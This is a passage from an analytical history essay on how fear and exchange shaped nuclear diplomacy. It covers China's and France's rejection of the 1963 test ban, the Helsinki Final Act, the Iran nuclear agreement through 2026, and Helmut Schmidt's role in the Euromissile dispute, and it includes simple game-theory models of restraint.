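Mao first called the atom bomb a "paper tiger" in 1946, in an interview with the American journalist Anna Louise Strong. He meant that it looked more terrible than it was, and that people, not one or two new weapons, decide wars. Foreign critics tended to leave out the second half of the doctrine, that communists should despise their enemies in the long run but take them seriously in each fight.

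Mao explained why this attitude was useful on 5 September 1958. Two weeks earlier, Chinese guns had begun shelling Quemoy, an island held by the rival, US-protected Chinese government on Taiwan. In *Speech, Mao Zedong at the Fifteenth Meeting of the Supreme State Council* (Mao, 1958), he told officials and public figures that the Americans were afraid of war, and added, "So are we." He thought the important question was which side feared war more, and that war was unlikely because the West did.

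He also said that China opposed nuclear war because it would be terrible. But he argued that if the imperialists chose to attack, they would do so whether or not the Chinese were afraid, and that daily fear would only discourage officials and the public. The Soviet Central Committee had condemned Malenkov three years earlier on much the same grounds. Both parties held that a government should not show fear to its own people or its enemies.

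Mao's public fearlessness is poor evidence of what he felt, especially since he had no bomb and faced a rival with many. In 1958 he described the contest almost exactly as a game of chicken. In January 1965 he told the American journalist Edgar Snow, in *Interview with Mao*, that "paper tiger" had been a figure of speech and that the bomb could of course kill people. He did not remember saying that China could survive a nuclear war better than others, but said he might have.

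In 1958, though, Mao met only one of the two conditions in the strict definition of a shared fear. He feared the same outcome as the Americans, but he did not think Chinese conduct could cause it. He said that if war came, the other side would start it. He said this while his artillery was bombarding an island under American protection, and he admitted that he had not expected a few shells to cause such a storm around the world.

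### A promised bomb and a broken promise

The shelling alarmed Moscow, which had been helping China to build a bomb. The help covered uranium enrichment, warhead design and missiles, and in October 1957, a month before Mao's speech, the Soviet government had agreed to supply a prototype. According to a Wilson Center study, Moscow expanded its help because Mao had backed Khrushchev after rivals nearly removed him from power that summer.

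Khrushchev withdrew the promise of a model bomb in June 1959, and by August 1960 he had recalled all the Soviet specialists on the project. The historians Shen and Xia argue that the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1958 unnerved the Soviet leaders and led them to withdraw their help. If so, Mao's display of confidence frightened his ally into withholding the weapon that would have made China less vulnerable.

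In 1957 Mao could expect to receive a bomb from Moscow, but by 1963 China had to develop its own. A test ban would have hindered that work, because China needed to test. The United States had by then carried out more than 300 nuclear tests and the Soviet Union more than 200.

### The statement of 31 July 1963

Beijing had warned Moscow before the treaty not to take on obligations in China's name, according to a document in the Wilson Center Digital Archive. When the three powers agreed on a text anyway, the Chinese government accused the Soviet leaders of betraying their own people and allying with the United States against China. The CIA's *Survey of Communist Bloc Broadcasts* (1963) records that Chinese editors also reprinted earlier Soviet attacks on a partial ban. A year before, a Soviet negotiator had made the same argument Beijing was now making, that a partial ban would let the Americans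 go on improving their weapons underground.

China's counterproposal was for every country to give up nuclear weapons altogether. The text, as printed in Peking Review (1963), lists four steps to take first:

- Countries would close all their military bases on foreign soil and bring home any nuclear weapons kept abroad.
- Nuclear-free zones would cover Central Europe, Africa, Latin America and the Asia-Pacific region, including the United States, the Soviet Union, China and Japan.
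- Nobody would export or import nuclear weapons or the data needed to make them.
- All nuclear tests would stop, including those underground.

A conference of all the world's heads of government would discuss both these steps and the complete prohibition and destruction of nuclear weapons.

Beijing probably did not expect anyone to accept this offer. The first step would have required the United States, with its bases around the world, to give up far more than anyone else, and the text did not provide for inspection, the problem that had held up the test ban for five years. The Soviet government complained that Beijing had copied the plan from Soviet proposals that Beijing had recently called illusions. The CIA's analysts thought the plan showed how much China worried about being isolated.

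A week later, on 7 August, China put its case directly to the United States. The two governments had no diplomatic relations, but their ambassadors in Warsaw met occasionally. Wang Bingnan told his American counterpart, John Cabot, that the treaty constrained countries without nuclear weapons while leaving the American arsenal untouched. The U.S. Department of State's *Telegram From the Embassy in Poland to the Department of State* (1963) also records that he listed the nuclear forces around China, in Guam, Korea, Taiwan and the Pacific fleet, as a threat that the Chinese felt keenly.

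Washington did not believe that China feared war. At a press conference on 1 August, President Kennedy had described a Chinese government "determined on war" as the route to its final success. Wang called this slander. Cabot answered by quoting a militant letter that the Chinese party had sent to Moscow in June, and said he could not reconcile it with what he was hearing. After the meeting, Wang stopped him to say that the Chinese were busy building up their country and would never try to break out of their borders. After years of talk about paper tigers, an ambassador's private assurance was not going to persuade anyone, so whatever fear existed in Beijing went unrecognized.

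### Did Mao discount nuclear war?

Many people at the time thought so, and there is some evidence for it. A Sino-Soviet Studies Group paper written for the CIA in 1961 contrasted Khrushchev's low-risk strategy with a much more aggressive one Mao had favoured since the winter of 1957–58. Mao also consistently expected less destruction than others did. In 1954 he told Nehru, the Indian prime minister, that new governments would arise after a nuclear war, whereas Nehru was sure nobody would survive. In 1965 he cheerfully described to Snow how mice, fish and birds were flourishing on Bikini, where the Americans had tested their bombs.

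Although Mao gave a low estimate of the bomb's danger, his actions suggest that he took the weapon seriously. In January 1955, while the United States was threatening China over Taiwan, he decided to spend scarce money on building one.

Mao's views on nuclear war changed very little between 1954 and 1965, so they can't explain why he went from supporting a test ban to furiously opposing one. The loss of Soviet help can explain it, although the timing is not perfect. In late 1960, after the Soviet specialists had left, the Chinese party still signed another joint call for a ban on tests, but such declarations had no practical consequences as long as no treaty was in sight.

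The Chinese leaders' private conversations also support this interpretation. On 12 August 1963 Chen Yi, the foreign minister, told Pakistan's ambassador that China could not sign because the treaty was "targeted against us". The Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Record of Conversation between Premier Zhou Enlai, Vice Premier Chen Yi* (1963) shows that Chen was worried about an American and Soviet monopoly and the chance that Washington would give nuclear weapons to India, with which China had fought a war the year before. Pakistan feared India too, so Chen may have chosen his examples to suit the ambassador. But Chinese leaders complained about the monopoly to every audience. In the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Zhou Enlai’s Discussion with a Kenyan African National Federation Delegation* (1963), Premier Zhou Enlai told Kenyan visitors in September that the nuclear powers had stopped testing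 in the atmosphere because they already had the data they needed.

Zhou overstated the case when he added that countries which signed lost the right to nuclear weapons. India and Pakistan both signed the treaty and later tested bombs underground, which it allowed. But testing underground would have been slower and more difficult for a country attempting its first explosion. The Soviets correctly replied that the treaty imposed identical obligations on everyone, but it restricted a country that had never tested a bomb much more than one that had already tested hundreds.

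China thought it was the target of collusion between Washington and Moscow, which the State Department denied, according to NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. Rejects China's Collusion Charge*. Only a month earlier, though, Kennedy had sought Khrushchev's help in stopping the Chinese nuclear programme. Historians disagree about how far the test ban served that purpose. According to Wang (2020), Gordon Chang sees the ban as the culmination of a long American effort to divide Moscow and Beijing, a view that later historians, including Lorenz Lüthi, have revised.

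In *The Sino-Soviet Split* (2008), Lüthi explains the quarrel mainly by ideology. He argues that Mao's growing radicalism drove the two parties apart over economic policy, Stalin's legacy and relations with the West, a thesis that H-Diplo's *Roundtable Reviews, Vol. IX, No 25* (2008) discusses at length. On this account, Mao had reason to attack almost any bargain between Khrushchev and Kennedy. This explains better than the desire for a bomb why the Chinese statement was so venomous and why Beijing aimed so much of it at Moscow. Mao could have had this motive and still feared nuclear war.

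### The first Chinese bomb

China exploded its first atom bomb on 16 October 1964. In the *Statement of the Government of the People's Republic of China* (1964), issued the same day, Beijing promised never to be the first to use nuclear weapons under any circumstances. It repeated that the bomb was a paper tiger, and said it had built one to break the nuclear monopoly and so bring abolition closer. It explained its objection to the monopoly bluntly: "They have it and you don't, and so they are very haughty." The prediction about abolition has done badly, since none of the countries that had nuclear weapons in 1964 has given them up.

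China's no-first-use pledge is only moderate evidence of fear. China had tested a single device and had no missile to carry it, so it gave up little by promising not to strike first. It may also have hoped to avoid an attack, as American officials had discussed bombing its nuclear plants before they could produce a weapon. But China has never withdrawn the pledge, and in 2024 its Foreign Ministry proposed that the five recognised nuclear powers turn it into a treaty.

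### When fear makes restraint harder

In the earlier worked example, greater fear made restraint easier because disaster struck both sides whoever caused it. Beijing described a different danger, in which countries with the bomb threaten those without it. Suppose China really did prefer general disarmament to any other outcome. Its payoff is 3 if everyone disarms, 2 if it has its own bomb, whatever the others do, and 1 − *d* if it goes without the bomb while the others keep theirs, where *d* is the loss it expects from nuclear attack or blackmail.

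If *p* is the probability that the others will disarm, holding back is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). That is at least 2 only if *p* ≥ (1 + *d*)/(2 + *d*). With no fear (*d* = 0), *p* must be at least one half. If the expected loss *d* is 2, *p* must be at least three quarters, and if *d* is 8, at least nine tenths. So the more China feared nuclear war, the more trust it needed before it could give up the bomb. In 1963 nobody in Beijing could have put the chance of American disarmament near one half.

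Evidence of the danger might persuade a government that is not afraid. But it would only harden the opposition of one that already fears the danger and thinks the proposed remedy would preserve its rival's lead. Chinese critics now voice the same suspicion about calls to slow AI. A broker would have to offer such a government a different bargain, perhaps one that also limits the leading country or gives the weaker side something in return.

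Chen Yi told the Pakistani ambassador that China's conditions for better relations with the United States were Taiwan, the Chinese seat at the United Nations, an end to the economic blockade and the removal of American bases. If Pakistan could persuade Washington to agree, he said, it would be impressive. Pakistan was a plausible go-between because it was an American ally on good terms with Beijing, but it had nothing to offer either side. In 1971 it carried the messages that led to Henry Kissinger's secret visit to China. By then China and the United States both wanted a counterweight to the Soviet Union, so they had a common enemy rather than a shared fear in the sense used here.

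### France refuses too

France also rejected the treaty. It had tested its first atom bomb in 1960 and was working towards a hydrogen bomb. On 29 July 1963, two days before the Chinese statement, President Charles de Gaulle announced that France would not sign, because the treaty did nothing to reduce the threat from the superpowers' arsenals. He turned down an offer Kennedy had made to discuss technical help that might make French atmospheric tests unnecessary. *Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper, professed astonishment that Chinese leaders were acting together with the French.

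France also refused to sign the treaty, although de Gaulle did not share Mao's view that nuclear weapons were a paper tiger, and France was about as exposed to a nuclear war as Britain and West Germany, which both signed. France had more to lose by signing. Britain already had hydrogen bombs, and West Germany had already given up making nuclear weapons at home, but France was halfway through its weapons programme and, like China, did not want to depend on an ally's weapons for its survival.

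France and China accepted a test ban once they no longer needed further tests to have a working arsenal. France held its last series of tests in 1995 and early 1996. China tested on 8 June 1996, declaring in its Foreign Ministry's *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs* (1996) that it favoured a comprehensive ban, and tested once more in July. That September both countries signed a treaty banning all nuclear tests, including those underground. The end of the Cold War had also made signing easier for everyone.

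## Two agreements built on exchange: Helsinki in 1975 and Iran in 2015

In 1963 nobody offered China anything in return for giving up nuclear tests. Governments that do not share a fear can still make a bargain if each has something the other wants. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975 and the Iran nuclear agreement of 2015 both look like such bargains, and European governments did much of the brokering. If either succeeded without a shared fear, then shared fear is not a necessary condition for brokering.

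### Borders in exchange for human contacts

The Final Act came out of the Conference on Security and Cooperation in Europe (CSCE), which brought together the United States, Canada and almost every European country. The Soviet Union had wanted such a conference since the 1950s, according to Foreign Office Historians' *Preparing for Helsinki* (2020). The Soviets mainly wanted the West to endorse the borders left by the Second World War, including the one through Germany.

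Western European governments instead asked for more "human contacts", which meant allowing divided families to meet, people to marry across the Iron Curtain, and foreign newspapers to circulate. They also wanted advance notice of military manoeuvres, so that no army could disguise preparations for an attack as an exercise. In June 1972 Japan's ambassador in London predicted that any result would come from parties "sleeping in the same bed but dreaming different dreams".

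Bürgisser and Zala, in *Geneva, Helsinki, and the Making of the CSCE*, quote this remark and a blunter one by Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, who told his Canadian counterpart in July 1973 that "wars were not caused by problems of marriages, visas, travel or tourism". He complained that Europe was sitting on a powder keg while the West wanted to talk about visits to grandparents. Gromyko may have meant it, but he was also using the danger of war as a reason to concede less in return for the border clause.

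The West gave up less on borders than many newspapers thought at the time. LSE's *Forty years later the signing of the Final Act of the Conference* (2015) points out that bilateral treaties had already recognised all these borders by December 1972. The Final Act also made frontiers inviolable rather than immutable, so neighbours could still change them by agreement.

West Germany cared about that distinction more than anything else in the security talks, because it hoped to reunite with East Germany one day. In April 1974 the delegates registered a sentence under which states could change their borders "only in accordance with international law through peaceful means and by agreement". West Germany worried that the Soviet Union would read the reference to international law as an extra obstacle. Hakkarainen's *A State of Peace in Europe* describes the eleven-month campaign to rewrite the sentence,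 during which West German talking points called inserting a comma an "indispensable goal". The final version dropped "only" and put the phrase about international law between commas. The United States took West Germany's request to the Soviet Union, and the two superpowers settled the wording.

### The package of July 1974

The neutral states made their clearest contribution to the agreement's section on human contacts. Moscow wanted the section to begin with a promise to respect each country's "laws and customs". Soviet law allowed officials to refuse almost any request to leave the country, so the promise would have cancelled most of what followed.

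In the spring of 1974 Finland presented a compromise that the Americans and Soviets had worked out behind the scenes. The nine members of the European Community rejected it. The index to the US Department of State's published documents has an entry for European suspicion of collusion between the superpowers. Washington kept trying, and on 22 June the Department of State, in its *Telegram From the Department of State to the Mission in Geneva* (1974), told the American delegation to encourage the Soviets to accept placing the Finnish paragraph under the principle of sovereign equality instead of non-intervention, and to discourage them from reinserting "laws and customs" elsewhere.

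Within days a package from the neutral states was under discussion in Geneva. Austria, Finland, Sweden and Switzerland were working with three non-aligned countries, Yugoslavia, Malta and Cyprus, and by the end of July all sides had a version they could accept. It had three connected parts:

- The section on human contacts would refer to the conference's general principles and would not mention laws and customs.
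- The principle of sovereign equality would recognise each state's right to determine its own laws and regulations.
- The last of the ten principles would commit states to respect their international obligations when they used that right.

Moscow could cite the second part when it refused a visa, and Western governments could cite the third when they objected. The first part included human rights among its general principles, so it did not favour only the Soviet side.

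Zartman and Touval would call the neutrals formulators here. Kydd's problem, that rivals have reason to doubt what a mediator tells them, hardly arose, because each delegation could read and judge the proposed text itself. Who proposed the text mattered because the Nine distrusted wording from the superpowers, and Moscow would have treated the same wording from the Nine as a Western demand.

The neutrals had their own interests. Switzerland was promoting its own scheme for settling disputes, and many Austrian families had relatives across the border. The conference decided by consensus, so every small state had a veto, which gave the others a reason to listen to it. But in June the Swiss government had doubted whether the neutrals could offer anything concrete. The talks also lasted another year after the package.

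By then the West had leverage of its own, because Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, badly wanted the Final Act signed at a summit. Moscow had asked for a July date, and in May 1975 most of the Nine's foreign ministers favoured using that date to extract the last concessions from the Soviets.

At Helsinki, the neutrals mostly brokered between Moscow and Western Europe, and Washington's position was somewhere between the two. Kissinger, by then secretary of state, told President Gerald Ford in August 1974 that the United States "never wanted" the conference. In May he had told the Syrian foreign minister that if it achieved security, "it will be an accident", as the US Department of State's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1969–1976, Volume XXXIX, European Security* records. Because the superpowers were not the main opponents, Helsinki is a good test of whether exchange can replace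 fear, but a weaker precedent for the Helsinki-style process that some propose between the United States and China.

### How much the fear of war mattered at Helsinki

The superpowers dealt with nuclear weapons elsewhere. In 1972 they signed their first agreements limiting missiles and missile defences, and in 1973 they promised to consult each other if there was a risk of nuclear war. Talks on cutting troops in Central Europe opened in Vienna that October, but only members of the two alliances took part.

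The provision for advance notice of military manoeuvres was the part of the Final Act that came closest to addressing a shared fear. According to the OSCE, the organisation that grew out of the conference, the provision responded to worries that an army could use a large exercise to launch a surprise attack. Advance notice works like the reassurance in an assurance game, because a government that knows an exercise is coming has less reason to mobilise against it.

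The superpowers did not really welcome advance notice of military manoeuvres, which suggests that fear of war was not driving them at Helsinki. Darilek (1998) credits the neutral and non-aligned states, which resented their exclusion from the Vienna talks, with championing the measure. American diplomats reported in a cable, later declassified (US Department of State, 2014), that one proposal was for 60 days' notice and that the Soviet side suggested five. The agreed rule was 21 days' notice for manoeuvres of more than 25,000 troops. It was voluntary, and on Soviet territory it covered only a strip 250 kilometres deep.

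Fear of war probably had a less direct effect. Nobody could hope to move a European border by force without risking nuclear war, so the West lost little by promising not to try. That may explain why the West was willing to trade the border clause. It does not explain what Moscow gave in return, because the West would have valued family visits just as much, and Moscow would have disliked them just as much, if nuclear weapons had never existed.

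### Limits on enrichment for relief from sanctions

Centrifuges that enrich uranium to less than 5 per cent for power stations can also enrich it to the roughly 90 per cent used in bombs. In 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed that Iran was secretly building an enrichment plant at Natanz. Western governments and Israel feared an Iranian bomb. Iran's leaders, who denied wanting one, feared sanctions and an American or Israeli attack. Each side therefore had an interest in keeping the other afraid, because Iran could bargain with its nuclear progress and the West with its sanctions and threats.

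The foreign ministers of Britain, France and Germany went to Tehran in October 2003, months after the invasion of Iraq had divided their governments. They persuaded Iran to suspend enrichment while they negotiated. In 2005 Iran offered to limit itself at first to about 3,000 centrifuges, but the United States, which was not part of the talks, insisted that Iran have none. The Europeans could not get American agreement, just as Churchill could not in 1953. Iran resumed enrichment in 2006, and by 2013 it had about 19,000 centrifuges.

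By then the Europeans had more to offer. In 2012 the European Union, which had been buying about a fifth of Iran's oil exports, stopped buying any. It could now reward Iran by lifting its own embargo, which made it what Zartman and Touval call a manipulator. Oman was also a broker. It hosted the secret American–Iranian talks of 2012 and 2013, at which the United States accepted that Iran might keep some enrichment, the point on which the European effort had failed.

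An interim deal in November 2013 tested the exchange on a small scale. Iran stopped enriching uranium to 20 per cent and received some of its frozen money in instalments. EU officials chaired the negotiations that followed between Iran and six powers (the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France and Germany) and drafted much of the text. The final agreement, which the negotiators announced in Vienna on 14 July 2015, set these main limits:

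- For 15 years Iran would enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent and keep no more than 300 kilograms of it.
- For ten years it would enrich with only 5,060 centrifuges.
- International inspectors would monitor its nuclear sites and supply chain.

American officials estimated that Iran would then need a year, instead of two or three months, to make enough material for one bomb. Iran had to act first, so it dismantled most of its centrifuges and shipped about 11 tonnes of enriched uranium to Russia. On 16 January 2016 inspectors confirmed that it had taken the required steps, and the same day the UN, the EU and the United States lifted their nuclear-related sanctions.

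The negotiators also had to decide what would happen if Iran cheated. Restoring UN sanctions would normally take a new Security Council resolution, which Russia or China could veto. Under the agreement, sanctions would instead return within 30 days of a formal complaint unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted, which a Western permanent member could veto. This "snapback" protected the West if Iran broke its word, but Iran had no comparable protection against the United States.

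### From the American withdrawal to the war of 2026

President Donald Trump took the United States out of the agreement on 8 May 2018, although inspectors had repeatedly found that Iran was complying. He objected that the limits would expire and did not cover missiles or Iran's support for armed groups. The United States reimposed sanctions within months and threatened to penalize foreign companies that traded with Iran.

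The Europeans tried to preserve the benefits Iran got from the agreement. They set up a company to handle trade outside the dollar system, but it completed only one transaction. Iran kept to the main limits for about a year, then exceeded them one by one, and by April 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 per cent. When talks on restoring the agreement opened in Vienna that month, Iran refused to meet the Americans, so EU diplomats carried messages between them. The talks failed in 2022.

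In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites during another round of American–Iranian negotiations. That August Britain, France and Germany, which had begun as brokers, started the snapback process, and UN sanctions returned in September.

A larger war began on 28 February 2026 with American and Israeli strikes. Naharnet's *Mediator Qatar says efforts ongoing to revive US-Iran talks* (2026) lists a ceasefire in April, a memorandum of understanding in June and then months of deadlock, mainly over the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil. Qatar and Pakistan now lead the mediation, while the Europeans are pressing Iran alongside Washington. EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026) reported that in November the United States and three European governments urged Iran to readmit inspectors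 to the bombed sites.

Qatar has drafted another exchange, described in Xinhua's *美国与斡旋方协调沟通 美伊谈判现转机？* (2026). Washington would end its naval blockade and release some Iranian assets, and Iran would let inspectors into the bombed sites and then reopen the strait. Nuclear talks would come later. In early December, Iran was studying the draft and the White House had not responded.

The head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council has ruled out sending the country's enriched uranium abroad, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*. Iran agreed to send enriched uranium abroad in 2015, and the United States later withdrew the concessions it had made in return. Iran therefore has an obvious reason not to give up its best asset first again.

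### Was there a common aversion to war?

Someone who holds that shared fear of catastrophe is necessary for European brokering can reply that everyone involved in both agreements wanted to avoid a war. That wish would be a common aversion in Stein's sense, even if nobody wrote it into either agreement.

The reply is stronger for Iran. In August 2015 President Barack Obama said that the choice was ultimately between diplomacy and some form of war. Iran's leaders did not want to be bombed, and each government could see how its own conduct might start a war. That comes close to the strict definition of a shared fear. Obama was trying to win votes in Congress, so the speech is weak evidence of what he felt. But the secret talks in Oman suggest that his government was serious about finding an alternative to war.

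However, the danger of war also existed from 2006 to 2012, when the two sides made no progress. Progress came after sanctions had made refusing a deal more damaging for Iran and Washington had dropped its demand that Iran enrich no uranium. The Iran case is therefore a doubtful counterexample to the claim that shared fear is necessary, but decent evidence that it is not sufficient. The present deadlock is further evidence of this. Qatar, which the fighting reached early, has as strong a motive to prevent another war as West Germany had in the Cold War, but it has not yet found terms that both sides accept.

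Helsinki is the better counterexample. Both superpowers dreaded nuclear war in 1975, but they had separate talks for it and cared little for the one measure that addressed surprise attack, and Washington barely wanted the conference. That fear may still have been necessary in the background, since nobody can test what would have happened without nuclear weapons. But if background fear is enough, the condition is almost useless to a broker, because any two nuclear powers meet it. The United States and China would already do so, whatever either of them thought about AI.

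### Do agreements based on exchange last less well?

In theory, both sides can gain from an exchange even if neither is afraid of anything. Suppose that each year the West can grant the East something worth 3 to the East, at a loss of 1 to itself. The East can grant the West something worth 3 to the West, at a loss of 2. If both deliver, the East gains 1 a year and the West gains 2. But in any single year the East would do better to take its 3 and give nothing back.

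If cheating ends the deal for good, the East must choose between a payoff of 3 now and 1 a year for as long as the deal lasts. Let *q* be the chance that the deal, if both sides honour it, survives from one year to the next. Honouring it is then worth 1/(1 − *q*), which is at least 3 only if *q* is two thirds or more. The West, which gains more from the trade, needs a *q* of only one third. So a side that doubts the deal will last has a reason to break it. In the assurance game, by contrast, a side that trusts its rival to hold back gains nothing by cheating, even if the game is played only once.

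Iran had grounds for such doubts before it accepted the deal. In March 2015, 47 Republican senators published a letter warning Iran's leaders that the next president could revoke the agreement "with the stroke of a pen". The order of the exchange made this worse, because Iran had already shipped out its uranium when Trump withdrew. The United States could therefore end sanctions relief without immediately losing what it had gained.

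Moscow got its summit and border clause at Helsinki on 1 August 1975, while the West had to wait for the family visits and newspapers. As the example would lead us to expect, Soviet authorities soon began arresting citizens who tried to monitor the human-rights promises. But the Final Act also provided for follow-up meetings, where Western and neutral governments could raise such cases year after year. In 1986 the participating states replaced the voluntary rules on manoeuvres with stricter ones that allowed inspections. The organisation still exists, although Russia broke the border principle in Ukraine in 2014 and on a far larger scale in 2022.

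The Iran agreement fell apart within three years, while Helsinki produced institutions that have outlived the Soviet Union. The difference may have little to do with the fact that both were built on exchange. Both were political commitments rather than binding treaties, but breaking a promise about visas was less dramatic than restoring sanctions on an entire economy. Agreements that rest more directly on a common fear also have a mixed record. The partial test ban of 1963 is still in force, but the United States left the 1972 treaty on missile defences thirty years after signing it, when it and Russia still had thousands of nuclear warheads.

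## West Germany and the missile dispute, 1979–1981

The Helsinki agreement did not limit the nuclear missiles aimed at Europe. In early 1977 the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a new missile with three warheads that could hit any city in Western Europe but could not cross the Atlantic. Cary (2019), in *Helmut Schmidt, Euromissiles, and the Peace Movement*, puts its flight time to European targets at six minutes and counts nearly four hundred SS-20s in place before the West had installed any comparable missiles. The superpowers' SALT arms talks dealt with intercontinental weapons, so no agreement covered the SS-20.

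Helmut Schmidt, the Social Democratic chancellor of West Germany from 1974 to 1982, raised the problem publicly in London in October 1977. By then the superpowers had roughly equal long-range arsenals, and Europeans had to ask whether an American president would risk an American city to save a German one. If not, Moscow could blackmail West Germany. Strategists called this danger "decoupling". Fear of nuclear war was part of the problem, because the more Washington feared Soviet retaliation, the less West Germans could count on American protection.

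On 12 December 1979 NATO made its "dual-track" decision. From late 1983 it would station 572 new American missiles in Western Europe, and in the meantime the United States would offer the Soviet Union talks on limiting such weapons. All 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles would go to West Germany, while five countries would share the slower cruise missiles. Both types could reach Soviet territory, so a Soviet leader who attacked West Germany could no longer expect the war to stay there.

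Two weeks later Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan. President Jimmy Carter asked the Senate to put off its vote on SALT II, the treaty on long-range weapons that he had signed in June. He also called for a boycott of the Moscow Olympics. Moscow refused to discuss medium-range missiles unless NATO first suspended its December decision, a condition Washington would not consider.

### Why West Germans felt more exposed

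The United States kept thousands of nuclear warheads in West Germany, many of them for artillery and short-range missiles. If NATO fired these at an advancing army, most would explode in East or West Germany, as West Germans had known since the Carte Blanche exercise of 1955. The Soviet SS-20 missiles added a threat to cities farther from the front.

Some people in both superpowers could imagine a nuclear war confined to Europe. In October 1981 President Ronald Reagan told a group of newspaper editors that he could see the two sides using tactical nuclear weapons against troops without either of them pushing the button. Soviet leaders publicly denied that a nuclear war could be limited. But in a 1979 Warsaw Pact exercise, whose maps Poland released in 2005, Soviet nuclear weapons struck West Germany, Denmark, Belgium and the Netherlands and spared Britain and France, which could have struck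 back with their own. Neither example proves that either side planned such a war, and military staffs rehearse many wars that their governments never intend to fight. Even a war limited to Europe, however, would have devastated West Germany.

Schmidt said much the same in private. In April 1980 he told Günter Mittag, a senior East German official, that war would be terrible for all Germans. According to an East German record in Chronik der Mauer, an online archive on the Berlin Wall, he added that he had told Carter that Carter had 50 hostages to deal with (the American diplomats held in Tehran), but that he himself felt responsible for 85 million Germans. That figure included Germans in East Germany and elsewhere in Eastern Europe. The record is second-hand, and Schmidt wanted East Germany to find him predictable. But he repeated the point in parliament on 17 June, saying that Germans would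 suffer from rising tension more than almost any other people in Europe (Deutscher Bundestag's *Plenarprotokoll 8/222* (1980)).

Unequal exposure to war can divide allies even if they agree about the enemy. Suppose a war in Europe means an expected loss, *d*, of 10 for West Germany but only 1.25 for the United States, because the fighting might stop before it reached America. Under the assurance game's 1/*d* threshold, West Germany would favour restraint if it saw at least a 10 per cent chance that the Soviet Union would reciprocate, but the United States would need to see an 80 per cent chance. If both put the chance at 40 per cent, West Germany would think the United States reckless, and the United States would think West Germany soft.

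Schmidt had done more than anyone to bring about the missile decision, so he was not soft in this sense. But he wanted the negotiations as much as the missiles, and by the spring of 1980 they had not begun.

### The quarrel over a freeze

That April, Schmidt began publicly suggesting that both sides stop deploying new medium-range missiles for three years and use the time to negotiate. NATO would have no missiles ready before late 1983, so in practice only the Soviet Union would have had to stop. But Carter rejected the idea in a letter to Schmidt in June.

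Before Carter and Schmidt met in Venice, Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, set out the objections to a freeze in a secret paper, *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Brzezinski)*. He argued that a freeze would make the Soviet lead look legitimate, and that by 1983 West European governments might find it politically impossible to end the freeze. He wanted Schmidt to leave Venice convinced that proposing a freeze in Moscow would lead Washington to start a public quarrel with him before the West German election that October.

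Brzezinski also complained that Schmidt kept telling Germans that the main danger was an accidental superpower clash, as in 1914, rather than Soviet aggression. He thought this had frightened voters into a "mood of appeasement". He predicted that Schmidt would present himself as a trustworthy emissary of the West, but thought most of the recent evidence was reason not to believe him. The exposure that led Schmidt to go to Moscow also gave his ally a reason to distrust him.

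The two leaders met on 21 June. Afterwards Carter told reporters they had no differences over Afghanistan (The American Presidency Project's *Italy* (1980)). The Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Cold War* describes the meeting as a "bitter argument" in its catalogue entry for the American record, and Carter later remembered it as the most unpleasant exchange he ever had with a foreign leader.

### Two days in Moscow

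Schmidt arrived in Moscow on 30 June with his foreign minister, Hans-Dietrich Genscher. The Christian Science Monitor's *Schmidt, in Moscow, calls for exit from Afghanistan* (1980) reported that he was the first Western leader to visit since the invasion of Afghanistan, and that he publicly called for the withdrawal of all Soviet troops. Der Spiegel's *So ein Begräbnis müßte jedes Jahr sein* (1980) reported that Edward Gierek, the Communist leader of Poland, had urged him to make the trip when they met in Belgrade in May. Poland belonged to the Warsaw Pact, but a war between the two alliances would have been fought there as well as in West Germany.

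The historian Kristina Spohr, in *The Global Chancellor*, portrays Schmidt as a "double interpreter" between the superpowers, in the words of her literary agency, David Higham Associates. Schmidt was careful not to claim a mediator's authority, and on 3 July he told parliament that he had asked nobody for a mandate, because he had gone to Moscow for West Germany. But Carter evidently found him useful as a messenger, whatever Brzezinski thought. In the same speech, printed in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Plenarprotokoll 8/229* (1980), Schmidt said that Carter had asked him to put two questions about SALT II to the Soviet leaders, and that Genscher had since taken the answers to Washington.

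The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, and his defence minister, Dmitri Ustinov, told Schmidt that the SS-20 had not upset the balance, since it increased neither the number of Soviet missiles nor their total explosive power. Schmidt answered that the number of warheads on Soviet missiles had more than doubled in ten years. Brezhnev would not begin a third round of SALT without knowing what would happen to SALT II. He also called Schmidt's proposal for a temporary freeze "unjust", because it would bind only the Soviet Union. The proposal had also failed in Washington, because it seemed to favour Moscow.

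Then Brezhnev made a new offer. The Soviet Union would discuss medium-range missiles with the United States at once, without waiting for the Senate to approve SALT II, and it no longer insisted that NATO suspend its decision first. He attached two conditions:

- The talks would have to cover the American nuclear weapons already in Europe that could reach the Soviet Union, such as those on aircraft.
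- Any agreement would take effect only once SALT II was in force.

Schmidt kept the offer secret until Genscher had briefed Carter. As a result, The Christian Science Monitor's *Schmidt and Brezhnev talk at -- and past -- each other* reported on 2 July that Brezhnev had "yielded nothing", and that some Westerners suspected Schmidt of playing to German voters when he hinted at progress. Franz Josef Strauss, the conservative candidate for chancellor, told parliament the next day that the offer was nothing new.

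Strauss was right about the conditions, which were familiar and unwelcome in Washington. But he was wrong about the offer as a whole, because Brezhnev had dropped the demand for a suspension, which had blocked talks since December. Schmidt himself said the result was not yet a breakthrough. Despite Brzezinski's doubts, Schmidt's report was also easy to believe, because Washington could check an offer of talks by accepting it, whereas it would have to take a broker's word that a rival was afraid.

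American and Soviet delegations met in Geneva in mid-October, less than two weeks after Schmidt won his election. They spent a month setting out their positions and disagreed about which weapons to count. Carter lost the presidency to Reagan during the talks, which adjourned in November without a result.

### Bonn's zero option becomes Washington's

The new administration was in no hurry to resume the missile negotiations. In March 1981 Hans Apel, the West German defence minister, told Vice President George Bush that the United States should do so (White House's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1981)). Schmidt and Genscher spent much of that year pressing Washington, their European allies and Moscow to accept a "zero option", under which the Soviet Union would scrap its SS-20s and NATO would not deploy its missiles.

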